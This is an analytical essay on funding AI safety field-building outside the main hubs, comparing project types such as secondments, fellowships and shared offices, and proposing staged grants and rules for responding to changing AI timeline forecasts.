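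Manifund publishes applicants' funding appeals and lets chosen individuals, known as regrantors, give money without a committee's approval. It therefore has more written reasoning about particular places, but most of it comes from applicants. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship argued in their Manifund appeal that the city would be cheaper than British or American hubs, open a path for African researchers, and suit people who struggle to get visas for those countries. A donor could support the fellowship without accepting any of these arguments. The largest gifts by Manifund's regrantors include $12,000 for an AI governance exchange focused on China and $200,000 for Forethought.

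A few funders do have a regional deadline, but it is a legal one. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop tests that the EU's AI Office could use. The office must enforce safety standards on manipulation by AI but lacks the capacity, and Founders Pledge wanted the tests ready before enforcement began. Europe got help quickly because an experienced team in Berkeley could do the work. The EU will be better able to enforce its rules, but Europe may not have gained more people who can design such tests.

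### What Kairos learned about early-career training

Kairos comes closest to linking timelines with a plan to work in more places. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which plans to spend some of it on regional organisers who would each support several student groups. Kairos also wants to start groups at more leading universities and let organisers spend time with groups elsewhere. It hasn't named the regions, so some of the regional organisers could work in places that already have many groups.

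When Kairos began in 2024, its staff feared that students would take too long to become useful if advanced AI arrived soon. They estimated that the best people they supported needed one to three years to have an impact, and considered a major change of direction. They now estimate five to nine months, and give this as their reason for doing more with university groups.

This change is striking for a funder with short timelines, but it concerns a small group. Kairos looked at roughly the top 10% of people in its remote research programme and the top 30% of its student organisers. It attributes most of the improvement to urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety immediately. A student who does this in Berkeley has many possible employers nearby, while one in Nairobi may have to emigrate, find remote work or start something new, and starting something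 new could easily take more than nine months.

Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes, and it believes many of them would not otherwise have done so. This is good evidence of recruitment into the field, but it doesn't show that the universities' own cities gained anything lasting.

### Why public funders start from a different place

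Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) is a public body whose purpose is to support research in developing countries, so it can't move its Nairobi budget to Berkeley when timelines shorten. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced an £80 million programme with IDRC and other partners to support AI laboratories at African universities and help African governments regulate AI.

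Another part of the British government, the AI Security Institute, funds safety work for reasons closer to those of private AI safety funders. It runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. The institute's grant to AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, shows that security money can be used outside the hubs too.

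A private funder can't treat all this public money as a substitute for its own. Development agencies want AI to be fair and useful as well as safe, so they may pay for a university's staff but not for work on catastrophic risk. A modest private grant could then add a safety researcher to an institution that already has offices, students and a good reputation with ministries. But if a development agency would have paid for that researcher anyway, the grant achieves very little.

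### Whether scarce grantmakers make the choice easier

Coefficient Giving says that people, not money, are now its main constraint. Each of its grantmakers is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and many newcomers direct over $50 million in their first year. If some of its money would otherwise stay unspent, then funding a centre in Delhi doesn't necessarily mean giving up a post in London. The break-even multiples calculated per dollar would matter much less to such a funder.

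It would still have to choose how its staff spend their time. Its 232 recorded AI and catastrophic-risk grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. It would have needed more than 1,000 grants the size of the Mexico City fellowship's to give away the same total. Its AI teams have about 43 grant staff, so each person would have handled 24 grants instead of five. Small grants in unfamiliar countries may also take longer to assess, since nobody on the staff knows the applicants or their referees. Finding founders, the method that shorter timelines encouraged, takes even more staff time per dollar than judging applications.

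A shortage of grantmakers can favour the hubs even when nobody prefers them, because a small grant may need its own investigation just as a large one does. One investigation can lead to a $1.6 million grant to LISA, while a new group in Budapest may need one for a grant of $22,450.

Local grantmakers could remove much of this disadvantage. SFF already gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for its fast grants. Ten similar budgets for people who know Nairobi, São Paulo, Delhi and other cities well would cost about $4.5 million, less than half a percent of Coefficient Giving's expected spending in 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff would assess ten people instead of perhaps a hundred projects. Those ten would need good judgement about both AI safety and their own country, and they might favour their friends, especially in a small community.

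Founders are harder to supply than money or grantmakers. If only one person in Nairobi could run either a policy unit or a training programme, more money and grantmakers wouldn't let the city have both. Nor would they help if that person was about to take a job in London.

Money is still scarce for the funder with a million pounds a year, so London and Nairobi compete for it. But what that million can add depends partly on what large funders usually support. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from December 2024, argued that Open Philanthropy could easily miss small, new organisations that needed less than $250,000. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has asked other donors to correct its blind spots and make new bets. A small donor who knows Nairobi well has an advantage in finding overlooked groups there. One who knows only London may struggle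 to tell whether large funders overlooked a Nairobi group or had good reason to reject it.

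## How to choose and stage projects under uncertain timelines

A funder who has found a capable group in Nairobi still has to decide what work to fund. The mixed forecast suggested earlier gives a 25% to 30% chance that the deadline falls before 2028, so the best first project produces something useful in 2027 and can grow if there is more time.

### Seven kinds of project compared

The times and ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the funder already has a good local leader in mind.

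| Project | Time to first useful output | Need for scarce hub staff | Value if AI arrives by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety staff at an existing institution | 3–12 months | Low | High |
| Secondment to a ministry or regulator | 3–12 months, much of it spent reaching an agreement | Low | High |
| Remote mentoring | 3–9 months | High | Medium |
| Fellowship that places people in a hub | 6–18 months | High | High for the field, low for the region |
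| Shared office | 3–12 months if the users already exist | Medium | Low to medium |
| University programme | 6–12 months for a course, 3 years or more for researchers | Low | Low |
| New research institute | 2–6 years with experienced staff | High | Low |

Adding staff to an existing institution is usually the best start, because it already has a payroll, an office and some standing with officials. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, by draganover and Robertson, reports that building an eight-person team inside Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, took about four months. Recruiting is easier in London, but universities elsewhere can produce safety research too. A group at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, which tests models with hostile prompts in English and Portuguese, and found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily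 on which minority the request targets. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, argues that such work needs people with a native command of the language and its context.

In Nairobi, the first hire could be someone who already works on AI safety in their spare time, because paying for half of that person's week would be quicker than recruiting a stranger. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* estimates that at most ten or so people work on AI safety in Africa, most of them alongside another job. That looks like an undercount, given the size of ILINA and the Cape Town fellowship.

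In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee to a ministry, often for a year or two. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of hiring in the field, notes that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A Kenyan with modest experience may therefore be able to take a post that is closed to an expert from London. The main weakness is that the ministry loses the secondee's knowledge when they leave, so the agreement should name a permanent official to work alongside them.

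Remote mentoring uses the time of senior researchers, who are among the scarcest people in the field. SPAR, the remote research programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If a funder pays for 20 trainees in Nairobi without finding new mentors, those trainees may take places that would have gone to 20 people elsewhere.

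Fellowships in the hubs are the strongest option for a funder who expects AI very soon and doesn't mind where people end up. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded organisations. However, MATS is more prestigious than most programmes and probably places people better. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone. None of those jobs is at an institution in Kenya, so a funder who wants to build one there could attach a guaranteed two-year post in Nairobi to each fellowship.

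Even the slowest projects can eventually be necessary. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has a couple of hundred members around the city's main university, offers a six-month scholarship and publishes research on overseeing AI systems. Much of that research comes from hackathons and volunteers, so a weekend project rarely grows into a research programme. The Latin American survey recommends a permanent laboratory to address this. A funder could start by paying two salaries inside a university and make the laboratory independent only when it outgrows its host.

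### Shared offices in more cities

One proposal is to open AI safety offices in cities where technology workers live but which have no such office, such as Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. Each office would house new organisations, independent researchers, remote employees and the local university group. The strongest argument for it is that people in mid-career often can't uproot their lives and move to Berkeley, however worried they are about AI. Another argument in the proposal is that the British and Bay Area communities already think differently from each other, and that more centres would make groupthink less likely.

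It concedes that anyone able to run a good office could do other valuable work, and that pulling people away from the hubs might do net harm. That depends on what the office's users would otherwise have done. The field gains if the office draws in a Seattle engineer who would have stayed at a software company, but it may lose if that engineer would have moved to Berkeley.

The proposal assumes that skilled people are already in the city and lack only somewhere to work. If so, an office could be useful within months, even on short timelines. The assumption is plausible in Seattle, but in Nairobi the office might open years before most of its future users finish training.

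People have tried shared offices several times, mostly in hubs. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, describe a centre that opened in September 2023 and soon housed Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and several training programmes. Lightcone, which supports the same community in Berkeley, opened an office there in August 2021 and decided to close it about a year and a half later, by which time 500 to 600 people had used it. Lightcone spent about $110,000 a month on rent, food and contractors, plus roughly $75,000 a year of its own staff's time. The total, about $1.4 million a year, is slightly more than the budget of a funder with a million pounds.

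A commenter on the closure guessed that 30 full-time workers would have been about a third less productive without the office, which would mean it added ten person-months of work each month. The commenter claimed that the same money could have provided salaries, housing and desks for 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be doing this work. The commenter was promoting such a project, and seems to have counted Lightcone's annual staff cost as a monthly one. Correcting that reduces the 50 people to about 31, and their first months of work would be worth less than an experienced researcher's. Even so, an office is worth much more if it lets people do work they couldn't otherwise do than if it gives established researchers a nicer place to work.

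Smaller offices are more relevant to most cities. In May 2021 the German fundraising organisation Effektiv Spenden rented 200 square metres in Berlin for itself and others who worked on similar causes. *Introducing TEAMWORK* reports that the office still needed a subsidy but was close to covering its costs, excluding staff time. Before leasing a building in Boston, organisers used *Interested in working from a new Boston AI safety hub* to ask who would come. About 112 people attended the launch party of the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which already had a FAR.AI employee as a member. FAR.AI has since opened an office in Singapore, its first abroad, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026). FAR.AI had also worked with a Singaporean government agency, so the hub may have had little to do with that decision.

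A sensible rule for Nairobi or São Paulo would be to rent desks in a host organisation first and lease a separate office only once about ten full-time people have agreed to use it.

### Sending founders to start new hubs

The founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub proposes a more active plan. An experienced organiser visits a city for three to six months to set up a hub with a local owner, following a written playbook that covers the venue, website, courses and events. The owner receives a competitive local salary and runs the project from the first day, so there is no handover when the organiser leaves. The organiser then advises the owner from abroad every week or two.

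The plan could reach places that wait-and-apply programmes miss. The map of AI safety communities that the founder used showed seven in Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands, and none in South Korea. But the schedule is optimistic. One visitor is supposed to start three or four hubs a year, which leaves three or four months for each if there are no gaps between them. The founder thinks the best length of stay is about six months, which would allow only two hubs a year. Visa rules also limit most foreigners to 15 days in Egypt and 30 in Rwanda, although Georgia allows a year.

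Nobody has yet tested the full plan. The outsiders who started the hubs in Singapore and Lisbon chose their own cities, so neither case shows that someone could repeat the process in city after city. The Lisbon hub had not yet run its first fellowship when its founder proposed the plan, so it hadn't met the plan's standard of a fellowship with ten graduates.

The visitors are also the kind of people who are hardest to hire in the field. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (April 2026) reports that advertisements for research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while those for other posts often attract five or fewer. Six months of an experienced founder's time could therefore be worth far more to the field than their salary. Local people may also need less help than planned for. The organiser of a Budapest group considered flying in an experienced researcher for a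 retreat in 2023 but was later glad not to have, because three local people with 6 to 12 months of study could answer the beginners' questions.

A funder could test the idea cheaply by paying a local owner for six months and sending a visitor for three or four weeks, a visit that some of the plan's critics think is long enough. If the owner keeps the project going between calls, a longer visit would add little. If nothing happens between calls, the funder probably has the wrong owner, and a longer visit would only hide the problem until the visitor left.

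### A three-year grant in stages

Suppose a funder offers £600,000 over three years to a new unit at a Nairobi university to test how AI systems behave in Kenyan clinics. The funder pays £60,000 for the first six months, £180,000 for the next year and £360,000 for the last 18 months. Everyone agrees on the tests before the first payment.

| Review | Expand if | Redirect if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
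| 6 months | The unit has finished one small test, and a clinic or ministry wants another | The work is sound but nobody outside the university wants it | There is no finished work and no credible leader |
| 18 months | A public body has changed a decision because of the work, and a second funder has joined | Trainees are good but have no local jobs, so money should move from courses to salaries | Nobody has used any of the work |
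| 36 months | Local staff can supervise newcomers, and outside reviewers rate the work as highly as an established group's | One part is excellent and the rest is weak | The unit would collapse without its first funder or its mentors abroad |

Staging makes failure cheaper. If the unit has a 70% chance of passing each of the first two reviews, the funder expects to spend £60,000 + 0.7 × £180,000 + 0.49 × £360,000, or about £362,000. If the funder also sets aside money for staff so that a failed project can close decently, £30,000 at six months or £45,000 at 18, the expected total rises to about £381,000. That is £219,000 less than the £600,000 a funder would spend by committing everything at the start and continuing to fund the project even if it was failing.

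The six-month review is the easiest to get wrong, because so little has happened by then. Budapest AI Safety launched in February 2023, and its first course attracted 22 applicants. Its second, shortly afterwards, recruited from the same students and attracted only 13, of whom seven finished. A funder who judged the group on applications would have thought it was declining, but the autumn course attracted 21 applicants and one member joined MATS. Funders should therefore use the first review to check whether the team can finish its work and whether anyone wants it, and wait until month 18 to assess growth and influence.

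Frequent reviews can also drive good people away. A young researcher who helps to support a family may turn down a post that could end in six months. The funder can reduce this risk by guaranteeing the leader's salary for the first 18 months, even if the first review changes the project completely. This would sometimes cost more than the £30,000 closing payment, but losing the only capable leader in the city would be worse.

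### Signs of failure

A training programme can look successful even when its graduates can't find jobs. The talent review finds that the field has too few senior staff to supervise the 2,000 or more people who will finish research fellowships in 2026. Warning signs include graduates taking a third fellowship because they can't find a job, and several graduates applying for the same post. A programme in Delhi could respond by training fewer junior researchers and more project managers, or by waiting to admit anyone until local employers have promised some jobs.

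Emigration is harder to judge, because a graduate who leaves may do excellent work. The useful measure is the number of people with at least two years' experience who remain in the region. If that number stays flat while the number of graduates rises, the programme is training people for hubs such as London. Latin America's training programmes still mostly send people abroad, and two of the best known, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI fellowship at ITAM in Mexico City, have closed. Some people who leave don't work on safety at all. In *Thoughts about AI safety field-building in LMIC* (2023), an organiser from Condor Camp describes meeting people who had left poorer countries for safety fellowships and ended up helping the leading companies make AI more capable.

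Depending on one funder does harm even while the money lasts. The Latin American survey found that American donors linked to effective altruism pay for nearly all of the region's safety programmes, which makes local institutions wary of joining what looks like someone else's agenda. A project is in danger if its largest donor pays for nearly everything and its reserves would last less than six months. A small contribution from the host university, even free office space, is better evidence of local commitment than another American grant.

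Short timelines can also make founders rush. *The hasty start of Budapest AI Safety* attributes the group's goals, which were so ambitious that they strained the team and probably reduced its long-term output, to perfectionism, timelines and general worry about AI. Early on, the group postponed the second half of its first course because of internal troubles, and most participants never came back for it. The people running its retreat also felt it was disorganised.

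Rushing is most dangerous when working with governments. The Condor Camp organiser advises newcomers to start by training a few colleagues, and to approach senior officials only after they have built a track record and received good feedback from experienced people. A poor first meeting could lead an official to turn to one of the many other groups that want to talk about AI. The organiser admits that this advice may be too cautious, since the first group to reach officials can set the terms of the debate.

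Government testing bodies offer evidence for both moving quickly and putting quality first. UK AISI's *First Progress Report* records that in its first 11 weeks the institute recruited an advisory board and several leading professors and announced four research partnerships, so a new body can move quickly without sacrificing quality when it has money and experienced people. But ICFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* reports that some AI companies said they chose to work with UK AISI because its work was the best, not because it was first.

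### When a new forecast should change the plan

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts three times in 2026, and at that rate it would change them nine times during a three-year grant. In August Lifland and colleagues felt somewhat more confident in their dates, but less than three months later they brought them forward sharply. A funder who redesigned a project after each update would leave the project's staff little time to carry it out.

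Most updates shouldn't change a project that is already under way. If its next useful result is due in 2028, a shift in a forecaster's median from 2045 to 2038 makes no difference. A funder also shouldn't count five forecasters as five pieces of evidence when they have all read the same study. In November, Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single reason for their update. They also published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

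Whether a project is worth finishing depends on how likely it is to be useful before AI arrives and how much it would still cost to complete. Suppose the funder originally thought the £600,000 grant worthwhile if the Nairobi unit had at least a 50% chance of being ready in time. After 18 months, the funder has spent £240,000 and could still get the same result for another £360,000. If nothing else has changed, the unit is now worth finishing if its chance of being ready in time is above 30%, because the remaining cost is 60% of the original. But if the new forecast also doubles the value of spending the money in London, the threshold rises to 60%. These thresholds assume that a late unit would be worthless, so they would be lower if it would still have some value after AI arrives.

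This is why the same forecast can justify cancelling a planned laboratory and finishing a similar one that is nearly ready. The November forecasts were a good reason not to begin a Delhi laboratory that would compete with automated researchers in 2029, but a weak reason to close a clinical testing unit that could deliver its first results within six months. Instead of closing, the unit might start its planned help for hospitals facing cyberattacks earlier and postpone its next group of research trainees.

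Other news can matter more than a revised timeline. If a foreign government cut off access to the models a unit tests, the unit might have to switch to open-weight models at once. A binding international moratorium would make slow projects more attractive, so the funder could move money from short courses to training local mentors. Evidence from the project itself also matters, such as Kairos's finding that its best participants were having an impact sooner than it had expected.

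The funder should write down in advance what would trigger an extra review, such as a doubling of the chance that AI arrives before the next result is due. When that happens, the funder should usually change the unit's task or bring forward its most urgent work rather than close it. A closure meant to be temporary can become permanent, as happened to some projects whose staff had moved on by the time grants resumed after the FTX collapse. If AI arrives later than the November forecasts predicted, a funder who kept the Nairobi team together can expand it in 2028 instead of having to find a new one.
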